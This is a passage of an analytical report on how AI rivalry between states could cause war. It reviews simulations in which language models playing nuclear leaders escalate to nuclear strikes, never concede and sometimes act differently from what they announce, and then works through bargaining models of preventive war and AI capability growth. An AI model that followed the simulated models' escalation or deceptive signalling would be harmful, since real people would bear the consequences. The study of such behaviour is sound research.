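### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can have language models play the leaders of nuclear powers, which lets them run experiments with deadlines that nobody could run on real states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once.

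Each turn, both players assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's move, announced what they would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved simultaneously. Payne gave them 30 actions, described in words, and ranked these on a numerical scale the players did not see. Complete surrender was −95, returning all forces to their positions before the crisis was 0, and all-out conventional war was 100. A limited nuclear strike was 450, a threat to destroy cities 850, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population 1,000. The player that chose the higher action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead in territory won the game outright.

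Nine games were open-ended and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a limit of 12 to 20 turns, which both players knew. If neither player had won by then, the one holding more territory won. The win counts in the table exclude the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Won, open-ended | Won, with time limit | Average action, open-ended | Average action, with time limit |
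|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 changed far more than the other two models. Payne found that the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in open-ended games to 900 in games with time limits. The scale ranks a threat against cities above a strike on a military target, so a peak of 900 does not in itself mean that GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon. The other models' average actions hardly changed, and with a time limit GPT-5.2 became about as aggressive as they already were.

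GPT-5.2's reasoning in one game shows how the turn limit could matter. It was competing with Claude for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 was behind. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

Opponents found this change hard to predict. In a game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 and thought GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier nuclear threat showed that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 of 20 turns, and Gemini dismissed its nuclear warnings as a bluff just before GPT-5.2 launched several nuclear strikes. A leader watching a rival stall quietly could make the same mistake,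 because the rival may stop holding back when time runs out.

The models never made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they chose was a return to the positions before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9 percent of their actions. Payne counted 285 conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 percent of them.

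### Whether the time limits caused the escalation

Payne used different scenarios for the games with and without a deadline, so the stakes differed as well as the time available. The open-ended games were about the loyalty of allies or a shift in power between the two states. In one game with a deadline, both players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, they read that losing would bring the imprisonment or execution of the leadership, and that "all options must be considered". Statements like these might lead a player to escalate even if it had forty turns.

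He acknowledges the problem but thinks time was the main cause, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. The scenario with the 12-turn limit gives this some support. It was a standoff over territory, without the threat of annihilation or the overthrow of the government, and GPT-5.2 still reached 850 or more in both its games. But one side was told that it was weaker in conventional forces and had to rely on nuclear deterrence. He also mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which the limit was not enforced and GPT-5.2 held back. These rounds come closest to a proper comparison, but he gives no results for them and does not list that scenario among those used in the nine open-ended games.

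Half of the twelve games with turn limits ended within two turns of the limit, which looks like the deadline effect in human bargaining. Some of this bunching would occur even if the limit had no influence on the players. Open-ended games lasted 21.6 turns on average, or about 16 without the two that ran to turn 40, and many games of that length would reach a limit of 12, 15 or 20 turns. The late nuclear moves by a losing GPT-5.2 are better evidence of a deadline effect than the bunching is.

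Players reached full nuclear war three times, but deadlines had less to do with this than they first appear to. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on turn 4 of a game with a 15-turn limit. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. It had chosen a final warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and a rule that simulated accidents raised both to 1,000, the value for full nuclear war. One of these accidents came on turn 5 of the same scenario Gemini was playing. The players in the turn 4 and turn 5 cases had plenty of turns left, so the instruction to strike first is a more likely cause than the deadline.

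The rules also partly explain why players made no concessions. A player that chose a lower action than its opponent lost ground, and conceding neither ended the pressure nor brought anything in return. A rival facing a leader's ultimatum can at least hope that complying will avert the penalty, but the game's time limit only ended play and fixed the result. A player that was behind therefore had no acceptable way to stop.

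### Rising and declining powers in the simulation

The games about a shift in power had no time limit. In their briefing, one player led a rising challenger and the other led a declining power. Payne reports that players in all these games argued for acting before an opportunity closed or the balance shifted. For a declining side, this is the standard motive for a preventive attack.

But Claude argued the same way when it played the rising side, which should normally gain by waiting. It cited a statement in its instructions that the opportunity might not come again, so it was partly repeating what it had read. The published rules also did not make the rising side stronger as the turns passed. These games show that models can argue for acting early when a briefing suggests it, but they do not test whether a real expected shift would change a player's choice.

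### Evidence from other simulations

Other simulations suggest that goals and wording can matter as much as time. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players acted for two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players avoided war, even when one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson cannot tell which difference between the studies mattered.

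Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 76 escalation scenarios in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. When they added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response, three of the models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often. This supports the suspicion that the stakes described in the briefings caused some of the escalation in the games with time limits.

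They also asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Payne's 21 games covered seven scenarios and six pairings with very little repetition, so another run might have produced different winners. The language of a prompt can also change the result. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models chose a move in the last round of a fixed game, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

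The 21 games are reasonable evidence that a model that seems restrained in one setting may escalate sharply in another. Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a strong reluctance to escalate, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently.

The games are much weaker evidence about governments. In 95 percent of them, at least one player reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher, while no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Real leaders have advisers, can talk privately and expect to die in a nuclear war.

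Exercises with human players avoid some of these problems. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A leader that readies its forces as a deadline approaches risks the same misreading, even if it hopes not to use them. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises on AI crises held by RAND, an American research organisation, in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants in discussing their response to a scenario. Running one such scenario with both a short and a long deadline would test the effect of deadline length more directly than any of the simulations above.

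### When a deadline hurries a rival and when it provokes one

The evidence suggests that a deadline hurries a side that can accept the terms but may provoke a side that sees the deadline as final defeat. Both have reason to wait before the deadline, so the leader may not be able to tell which kind it faces.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A desperate escalation has a 5 percent chance of causing one and otherwise makes the leader drop its demand, so the rival loses 50 on average by escalating. When the deadline arrives, the rival can concede, accept the penalty or escalate, and it picks the option with the smallest average loss.

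| Cost to the rival of conceding | If the penalty costs it 30 | If the penalty costs it 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Concedes | Concedes |
| 40 | Accepts the penalty | Concedes |
| 400 | Accepts the penalty | Escalates |

The rival in the middle row gives in to the heavier penalty, much as bargainers in Fuchs and Skrzypacz's model make more deals when the outcome of disagreement is worse. But the rival in the bottom row, which would have put up with sanctions, risks nuclear war when faced with the heavier penalty. A leader that doesn't know which rival it faces cannot assume that a harsher threat is a safer way to enforce its deadline.

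## How an expected shift in power can make a settlement impossible

In the last example, the loss from conceding was a fixed number. In practice, much of that loss depends on what a government expects to happen afterwards. A state that gives something up this year may have to bargain again next year from a weaker position, which creates a commitment problem. If it expects to lose enough strength, nothing the other side can credibly offer will make up for that decline, even when both governments want to avoid a war and agree on who would probably win it.

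Fearon set out the argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and Powell extended it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). In their models, the declining side expects to be weaker later, and the rising side expects to be stronger. An AI leader is the declining side if its lead is shrinking, and its rival is the declining side if the lead is widening. In a preventive attack, the declining side attacks now to stop its expected loss of power.

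### A bargain in two periods

Suppose two states are dividing something with a total value of 1. They receive a fraction 1 − *δ* now and the rest, *δ*, later, and they can agree on a different division for each period. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. The declining side would win a war now with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> and a war later with a lower probability, *p*<sub>2</sub>. War reduces the declining side's payoff by *c*<sub>D</sub> and the rising side's by *c*<sub>R</sub>, as fractions of the value still at stake when it starts.

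Fighting now is worth *p*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>D</sub> to the declining side. To work out what peace is worth, start with the later period. The rising side would then win a war with probability 1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>, so fighting would give it 1 − *p*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>R</sub> of the remaining value. It will not settle for less, which leaves at most *p*<sub>2</sub> + *c*<sub>R</sub> for the declining side. In the first period, the most the rising side can do is concede everything. For the declining side, peace is therefore worth at most

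(1 − *δ*) + *δ*(*p*<sub>2</sub> + *c*<sub>R</sub>).

If *p*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>D</sub> is greater than this, the declining side does better to attack, whatever the rising side offers.

Let *δ* be 0.9, so that a tenth of the value belongs to the present. The sides are evenly matched now (*p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5), and war would cost each of them 0.1. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40 to the declining side. Suppose it expects its chance of winning to fall to 10 percent. The rising side will then leave it at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 of the remaining value, so peace is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and the declining side attacks. If it expects its chance to fall only to 35 percent, peace can be worth as much as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.51, and a settlement is possible. The declining side attacks if it expects its chance to fall below about 23 percent.

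In the first case, war gives each side 0.40, while an even split in both periods would give each 0.5. But once the rising side can win with 90 percent probability, it can get 0.8 of the remaining value by fighting and has no reason to keep accepting half. The declining side knows this in advance, and nobody can enforce the even split it would otherwise accept.

These figures assume that the declining side will later get the best terms the rising side could tolerate. In Fearon's own model, the rising side makes all the demands and leaves the declining side only what that side could get by fighting, which is *p*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>D</sub>. With *p*<sub>2</sub> at 0.35, peace is then worth at most about 0.33 to the declining side, so it attacks after all. An expected fall of about 7 percentage points is enough to cause a war on these terms, compared with about 27 points on the more generous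 ones. For falls between those sizes, the outcome depends on how hard the rising side will bargain once it is stronger.

### What the declining side is afraid of

In Fearon's model of preventive war, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, rather than a later attack, as other accounts often assume. He illustrates this with the Gulf War. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough of the oil the United States needed to have a great deal of bargaining power over it.

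The declining side would have no need to attack now if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, because its bargaining position would then not deteriorate. But in the example, a later war would be worth nothing to the declining side (0.1 − 0.1 = 0), so the rising side would not believe the threat. Neither side can therefore make a credible promise that would help them both.

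Better information doesn't make a settlement possible either. In the one-shot model with full information, a state always prefers to buy off a dissatisfied opponent, however much that takes. Powell thinks this is a strange way to explain 1939. British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims for years and made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became more confident that they understood what he wanted, and more willing to fight.

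The rising side would gladly compensate its opponent in advance, but it can offer only what it has now. In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell notes that loans or foreign aid can ease the problem by increasing what the rising side can hand over immediately. In the example, it would need another 0.12 (0.40 minus 0.28), which is more than the entire value of the first period.

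### How nuclear retaliation changes the calculation

Now suppose that war would cost each side 0.6 because both have nuclear weapons.

| Declining side's chance of winning later | Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 35 percent | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 10 percent | 0.6 | −0.10 | 0.73 |

Retaliation makes attacking now worse for the declining side and makes peace better. An attack now would leave it worse off than giving up everything. Peace becomes more valuable because a declining side that can still retaliate later remains dangerous to coerce. The rising side will leave it as much as 0.7 of the remaining value, even though the declining side would lose a war nine times out of ten. Either effect alone would prevent the attack in this example.

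The two effects depend on different weapons. The declining side hesitates to attack because the rising side can retaliate today, and it can tolerate decline because it will be able to retaliate itself in future. If it expects its missiles and submarines to become useless because of the rising side's AI, as Pimpale thinks they could if the lead is large enough, *c*<sub>R</sub> returns to 0.1 in the later period and the value of peace falls from 0.73 to 0.28. All-out war is still worse, at −0.10, but the declining side has much more reason to look for an option short of it.

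The declining side could also turn to sabotage. Suppose a campaign against the rising side's data centres has a 10 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. If it doesn't, it has an even chance of stopping the shift. The declining side keeps half the value if the shift stops and gets 0.28, as before, if it continues. The campaign is worth about 0.34, so the declining side prefers it to waiting, although it would never start a nuclear war deliberately. The political scientist Jack Levy similarly argues that even a limited shift in power, well short of one state overtaking the other, can provoke a limited preventive strike.

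*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a state that is about to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It concludes that the commitment problem adds significantly to the risk of war. That is a fair reading of the model if superintelligence would end the other side's ability to retaliate. If the other side could still retaliate, the third row of the table fits better, and even a very large shift might not make an attack worthwhile.

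### Why size and speed both matter

Powell's version covers many kinds of bargaining besides war. It requires only that two parties divide a stream of benefits, cannot commit to future divisions, and can each use some kind of force to secure a share, destroying part of the whole in the process. Bargaining then fails if power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total value minus what the two parties could each secure alone.

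In the first example, each side could secure 0.40 by fighting now, so the surplus is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. By waiting, the rising side could secure 0.8 of the remaining value, which is 0.72 of the original total. This would improve its position by 0.32, more than the surplus, so the two sides fight. If the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 35 percent, the rising side's position improves by about 0.10, which the surplus can cover. When almost all the value lies in the future, no settlement is possible if the declining side's chance of winning falls by more than the two sides' combined war costs. Those combined costs are also the width of the bargaining range in the one-shot model.

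A slow decline gives the rising side time to compensate the declining side. Suppose the declining side's chance still falls from 50 to 10 percent, but by 5 points a year for eight years, and that both sides value each year 10 percent less than the one before. After those eight years, only 43 percent of the total value is still to come. The rising side can let its opponent have most of the benefits until then, which can make peace worth almost 0.60 to the declining side.

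However, Krainin (2015) showed that even relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist long enough. Suppose the same eight-year decline occurs, but both sides value each year only 1 percent less than the one before. When the decline ends, 92 percent of the total value is still to come. The rising side will then be able to secure 0.8 of that, or 0.74 of the original total, which leaves at most 0.26 for the declining side. The declining side would do better to attack at the outset, which is worth 0.40 to it, even though its chance of winning never falls by more than 5 points in a year. Patient governments are more prone to this kind of war because they care more about the distant future.

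Krainin also found that a shift may lead to war only after a delay. For example, a state might expect its chance of winning to drop from 50 to 10 percent all at once, five years from now. If it discounts the future by 10 percent a year, it can accept a settlement for the first few years because it loses nothing by waiting to attack. In the last year before the drop, it faces the original two-period problem and attacks. Several years of peace are therefore poor evidence that a state has accepted its decline.

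A "period" in these models lasts as long as it takes to renegotiate or organise an attack. If two governments need six months for either, all the change in those six months counts as one step. An AI gap that changes modestly each week could still change too much between rounds of talks for a settlement to be possible. Stalling makes this worse, because a rising side that spends a year asking for clarifications turns a year's gradual change into a single step.

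### Related problems

Powell found that an advantage to striking first has the same effect as a rapid shift in power. A state that talks when it could attack gives its opponent the chance to attack first. Suppose that whichever side strikes first wins 65 percent of the time and that war costs each side 0.1. A state that waits risks a fall in its chance of winning from 65 to 35 percent, and this drop of 0.3 is greater than the combined cost of war, 0.2. Both sides would still prefer some divisions to war, but under any of them at least one side would do better by attacking first. Writers on the subject call such an attack preemptive rather than preventive. According to Levy, a state that preempts does not want war but feels it has no choice, while a state acting preventively wants war soon to avoid the risk of a worse one later.

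Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first in July 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle by narrowing the range of safe agreements. A new cyber weapon may be different, because the other side would have had no time to get used to it.

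A government can also fear a shift of power at home. In another of Powell's models, the faction in office decides whether to settle or fight. Suppose it keeps 80 percent of what the state has while in office and 20 percent if it loses office. It has a 40 percent chance of staying in office if it settles, and a 90 percent chance if it fights and wins. The state has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the total value. The best settlement the opponent would accept gives the state 0.6 of the total value, and the ruling faction can expect to keep 0.26. The faction can expect about 0.30 from war, so it fights, although the country would be better off settling. Compellence is especially likely to create this problem, because a leader who visibly gives in to a foreign demand may not last long.

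The cost of staying ahead can be another reason to attack. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the United States would have to be able to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union than the Soviets could hope to inflict in return. If the cost of this continued indefinitely, he thought, it would "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. He seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but he worried that the country would have to pay for it forever, whereas it would have to fight a successful war only once. A government spending heavily every year to keep a lead in AI could reason the same way.

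### Build-ups that the other side can see

The shifts in power discussed so far happen by themselves, as when one economy grows faster than another. But a government often chooses to become stronger. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, and that this changes the conclusion about whether a settlement is possible.

Suppose a state is considering a weapons programme that would raise its chance of winning a war from 50 to 90 percent, and that its opponent can see everything it does. The weapons would take time to build, and the opponent would attack before they were ready, leaving the state with a payoff of 0.40 from war. If the state does nothing, it can keep an even split worth 0.50. The threat of preventive attack therefore deters the state from starting the programme, and there is no war.

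Secrecy removes this protection. If the state could complete the programme unnoticed, it would keep half of the value now and could secure 0.8 of the rest later, for a total of about 0.77. If the opponent finds out in time, it attacks and the state gets 0.40. Ignoring the cost of the programme, the state gains on average from trying in secret if the chance of discovery is below roughly 73 percent.

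The opponent can work this out too, and may attack without proof of a programme. Peace can be worth up to 0.64 to it if there is no programme, and at most 0.28 if there is one. Even on the most generous terms, it does better to attack once it thinks a hidden programme is more than two-thirds likely. It may then attack a state that has no programme. Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the political scientist Matthew Adam Kocher explains their reasoning clearly in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. The Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear weapons programme.

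Kocher concludes from this that the classic commitment problem cannot explain preventive war. That goes somewhat too far, because the conclusion holds only for shifts that a government chooses and that others can fully observe. He also concludes that the United States would be in a good position to deter China from building a navy able to project power around the world, because such a navy would take decades to build and would be easy to see.

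An AI programme fits this picture less well than a navy does, because outsiders have trouble judging its progress. Much of a country's AI strength may also be a by-product of companies developing AI to sell, and the government might be able to stop developing AI only at an enormous cost to the economy. To that extent the shift resembles ordinary economic growth, which a threat of attack can't easily deter even when everyone expects it.

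The argument also assumes that the opponent would attack. With war costs of 0.6 it would not, so a nuclear-armed state could build up openly. Power would then shift greatly without war, which differs from the peaceful outcome Debs and Monteiro describe.

A demand to halt an AI programme makes sense in this framework because the declining side cannot get adequate compensation for the shift and so tries to prevent it. If the rising side stops and the odds stay even, an even split lasts and is worth 0.5 to each side, more than the 0.40 from war. For this to work, the declining side must be able to tell whether the programme has stopped before the shift has gone too far. A rising side that stalls successfully gets what it would have got from a secret programme, even though the declining side knows what the rising side is doing.

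### When the two sides expect different futures

The model assumes that both sides foresee the same shift in power. But governments may disagree much more about the future of AI than about the present balance of forces, and each may expect the shift to favor it.

Suppose the sides are evenly matched today, but each thinks it will have a 90 percent chance of winning later. Each then expects to get 0.72 of the total value by waiting. A lasting settlement would have to give them 1.44 between them, which is more than the total value, so they cannot agree on one. Neither wants to attack now, because war now is worth only 0.40 to each. Both therefore wait, and each is glad that the other is waiting too. A rival could then stall without much resistance, because the leader also expects to gain by waiting.

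If both sides expect their chances to fall to 10 percent, each compares 0.40 from attacking now with at most 0.28 from peace. They cannot both be right, but both would quickly sign an agreement that froze the present balance if they trusted it to last. Otherwise, each has reason to attack before the other does. One side could say that it also expects to decline, but this would not help much, because a rising state would say the same thing to avoid an attack.

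Economists have studied mutual optimism in ordinary bargaining, where nobody can attack. Ali (2006) gives a simple example with two dates. Whoever makes the offer on the second date can take everything, and each side is certain it will make that offer. If the value to be divided shrinks to 60 percent by then, each side expects 0.6 from waiting. Together they want 1.2 today, but there is only 1 to divide, so they delay agreement.

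Yildiz proved in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* that two optimistic sides will agree at once, rather than delay, if both will remain optimistic for long enough. Adding one earlier date to the example shows why. Both sides know that they will not agree on the middle date and will have to wait for the last one. From the first date, the prize on the last date is worth only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to each of them. Together they now want 0.72, which is less than the whole, so they can settle immediately. The result is the same with more dates, because each side knows that its opponent will also be optimistic on the next date and will not concede much.

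Yildiz's result suggests that persistent disagreement about AI is less dangerous for negotiations than it first appears. The result does not carry over completely, since states can fight and his bargainers cannot. Two later findings also show that optimism can still matter. In *Waiting to Persuade*, Yildiz (2004) showed that optimists may delay agreement for a very long time if they expect to learn something. Each side believes that events will soon prove it has the stronger position, and that the other will then accept worse terms. If they expect to learn only very slowly, they settle at once.

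This seems a good description of how a leader and a rival might view the next generation of AI models. If each expects its own new model to impress the other within months, both would want to wait until then to settle. A rival that stalls for this reason may be acting in good faith, since it may believe that the leader will be more reasonable after seeing the rival's new model.

The second finding, from *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, is that optimistic players delay agreement when they expect bargaining power to become more durable. An approaching election has this effect because the winner will hold power for years and each party expects to win. Two governments would have the same reason to put off a settlement if each expected to come out ahead in the next stage of AI and believed that stage would fix their relative positions for good.

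### How often states fight preventive wars

Randall Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* points out that shifts in power have only sometimes led to war, even though declining states seem to have a strong reason to attack. In his account, leaders of declining authoritarian states preferred preventive war, but no democracy had ever started one. Declining democracies instead accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own forces.

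Part of the disagreement is about which wars to count. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. *Putin's Preventive War* argues that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was also preventive. Its other examples since 1945 include China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956. Israel was a democracy, and so was the United States when it invaded Iraq in 2003, which Kocher also counts as preventive. But neither was a declining great power attacking its main challenger, the case Schweller had in mind and the one closest to a confrontation over AI. Historians can also describe almost any attack as preventive, since few governments go to war thinking their position would improve if they waited.

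The theory predicts that such wars will be uncommon, because the shift must be larger than everything the two sides would save by not fighting. Powell concedes in his survey that this seems to require a very large shift, and adds that states can usually offset part of a shift by spending more on arms. The best statistical support he found comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power are more likely to pass laws that make their policies hard to change. A study of 30 randomly chosen civil wars linked changes in foreign support to the end of the fighting. Powell considers it an open question how important shifting power is as a cause of conflict.

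Another explanation follows from Debs and Monteiro's argument. If the threat of attack deters states from attempting large and visible build-ups, there will be few wars of this kind and few of the shifts that would cause them. This explanation is hard to test, because a state that abandoned the idea of a build-up may have left no trace of it.

Governments also respond to the shift they expect, which may not be the one that occurs. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, modelled the spread of new weapons as a matter of chance and found that war is more likely when the expected shift is large, probable and lasting. A state may therefore attack to prevent a shift that would never have happened, or do nothing before a very large one.

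Bas and Coe think the second mistake helps explain why the United States let the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb. In June 1946 President Truman wrote a note to himself about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin, but he did not act on it. Bas and Coe argue that American leaders expected the Soviet programme to take much longer than it did, and the Soviet test in 1949 surprised them. Other historians put more weight on moral objections and on how unprepared the United States was for another war. If Bas and Coe are right, this error helped keep the peace in the late 1940s, and a government with a more accurate forecast might have been more tempted to attack.

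They also found that a state is more likely to attack now if it expects a war later anyway. This differs from Fearon's result because new weapons can spread to one side and then the other. A state that gets a weapon first knows its advantage may not last, so it has become the declining side and may want to use the weapon while it can. An AI lead that both sides expected to be temporary could have this effect, and the state behind might fear an attack when the gap is widest.

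Governments can sometimes find a safer response than war. *Hedging for Better Bets* presents a model in which the declining state does not know whether the rising state's aims conflict with its own. Under limited containment, a hostile state harms its own interests by pretending to be friendly, so cooperative behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. That evidence can be enough to avert a preventive war even when the shift in power is large. Containment will not help in this way if the declining state already knows the two states' goals are incompatible, which a rival might conclude after receiving an ultimatum.

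Military plans may also explain some of the variation. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, examined twelve shifts in power among the great powers between 1860 and 1945. He argues that war was likely when the declining state planned to win by rapid manoeuvre, and that the shift passed peacefully when that state expected a long war of attrition. Twelve cases are too few to prove this, but it fits the model well, since a state that expects a quick victory puts a higher value on fighting now. A government that believed a cyberattack could cripple its opponent within hours would be in a similar position, whether or not the attack would work.

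## How fast an AI lead can grow or close, and how well rivals can judge it

The bargaining models treat the expected shift as a number that both governments know, such as a fall from a 50 to a 10 percent chance of winning a war, but nobody has such a number for AI. Analysts mostly publish estimates of how many months China trails the United States, and a lead in months can stay the same while the balance of power changes a lot.

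### Three measures of a lead

The lead in months is the time since the leader's best AI was as good as the rival's is now. The capability ratio is how many times more capable the leader's AI is than the rival's on some numerical scale. The power ratio compares the military and economic strength that each side can use.

If capability doubles every *d* months, a rival that is *L* months behind faces a capability ratio of 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>.

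| Lead in months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

If a rival stays six months behind while the doubling time shrinks from a year to a month, the leader goes from 1.4 times the rival's level to 64 times. Even if the rival halves its lag to three months, the leader ends up at eight times its level.

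The lead in months also changes slowly when the leader speeds up. Suppose a leader that is six months ahead starts improving twice as fast while its rival keeps its old pace. Six months later, the rival has reached the level the leader had when it sped up, so the lag is still six months. But the leader has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace, so the distance between them has doubled. After a full year, the lag has grown to only nine months, while the distance is three times what it was at the start.

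The capability ratio has a different weakness because its value depends on the scale used to measure capability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

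The ratio of the two states' power matters most in a confrontation, and it need not closely follow the ratio of their AI capabilities. If each doubling of capability added 10 percent to a state's usable power, a leader with 64 times its rival's capability, or six doublings, would have only about 1.8 times its rival's power. If each doubling added 50 percent, the leader would have about 11 times its rival's power. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between, say, cyber operations and shipbuilding.

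### When growth accelerates and when it fizzles

Growth accelerates if better AI speeds up AI research by more than the remaining research gets harder. Most recent work models capability *A* as improving at a rate of *kA<sup>r</sup>*, where *k* is a constant. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

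Ord explains that *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β* in a model where AI does all the research and the supply of computing power is fixed. *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many of them achieve less than twice as much. *β* measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. With invented values of 0.6 for *λ* and 0.4 for *β*, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last. If the two values are swapped, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15 percent longer. If a rival stayed six months behind, the capability gap would keep widening in the first case and gradually close in the second.

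Equations of this kind treat improvement as continuous, and Ord argues that this makes an explosion look easier than it is. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help to build the next. Capability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if there are infinitely many rounds before then, which requires the length of each round, which Ord calls the generation time, to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

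An example that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how quickly an AI lead could grow. AI researchers double their own speed in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, and so on, until growth becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. The leader would have twice the capability of a rival six months behind on the same path after 42 months, four times after 45 months, and 16 times just over two months later.

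Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to come anywhere near zero. Improving the software around a model may take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. If no doubling in the example could take less than three months, the ratio would rise to 4 and stay there for as long as growth continued. The shortest possible doubling time therefore limits how far ahead of the rival, as a ratio, a fixed lag can put the leader.

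Growth may also reach a limit, set for instance by the available training data, chip design or flaws in the system that began the process. If the same limit applies to both sides, a rival six months behind will reach it six months after the leader, and the ratio will fall back to 1. In the bargaining models' terms, the leader would be the rising side during the acceleration and the declining side afterwards. The two sides could also stall at different levels if each side's own system limits its growth.

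No government could tell from recent progress which of these futures it was in. Whether growth explodes depends on how the returns to research behave over the whole path, and Ord shows that data from any limited stretch of it can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. For example, monthly growth that rises from 10 to 20 to 30 percent looks like a runaway process, but it also fits a curve that never reaches infinity. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which would be more informative. He also points out that a speed-up could be dangerous even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

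### What closes a lead

A trailing rival can read the leader's published methods and skip the experiments that failed. It can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms are helping to supply the data. The committee was arguing for countermeasures, so it had some reason to stress this explanation over Chinese ingenuity.

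Distilling a leader's model can shorten a rival's lag but cannot easily turn it into a lead, because the rival needs a better model than its own to learn from. If distillation takes three months and the leader releases each model as soon as it is ready, the rival can stay three months behind. But if the leader first uses each model privately for six months, the rival will be nine months behind, even if comparisons of released models show a smaller gap.

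A rival could get around this by stealing a model the leader has not released. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that companies at the frontier are far from ready to stop a determined state, and cites RAND research that puts adequate defences years away. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But the rival would still need chips to run the stolen model. With a fifth of the leader's chips, it could run only a fifth as many AI workers, and if the leader is using its own AI workers to build the next model, the gap will soon open again.

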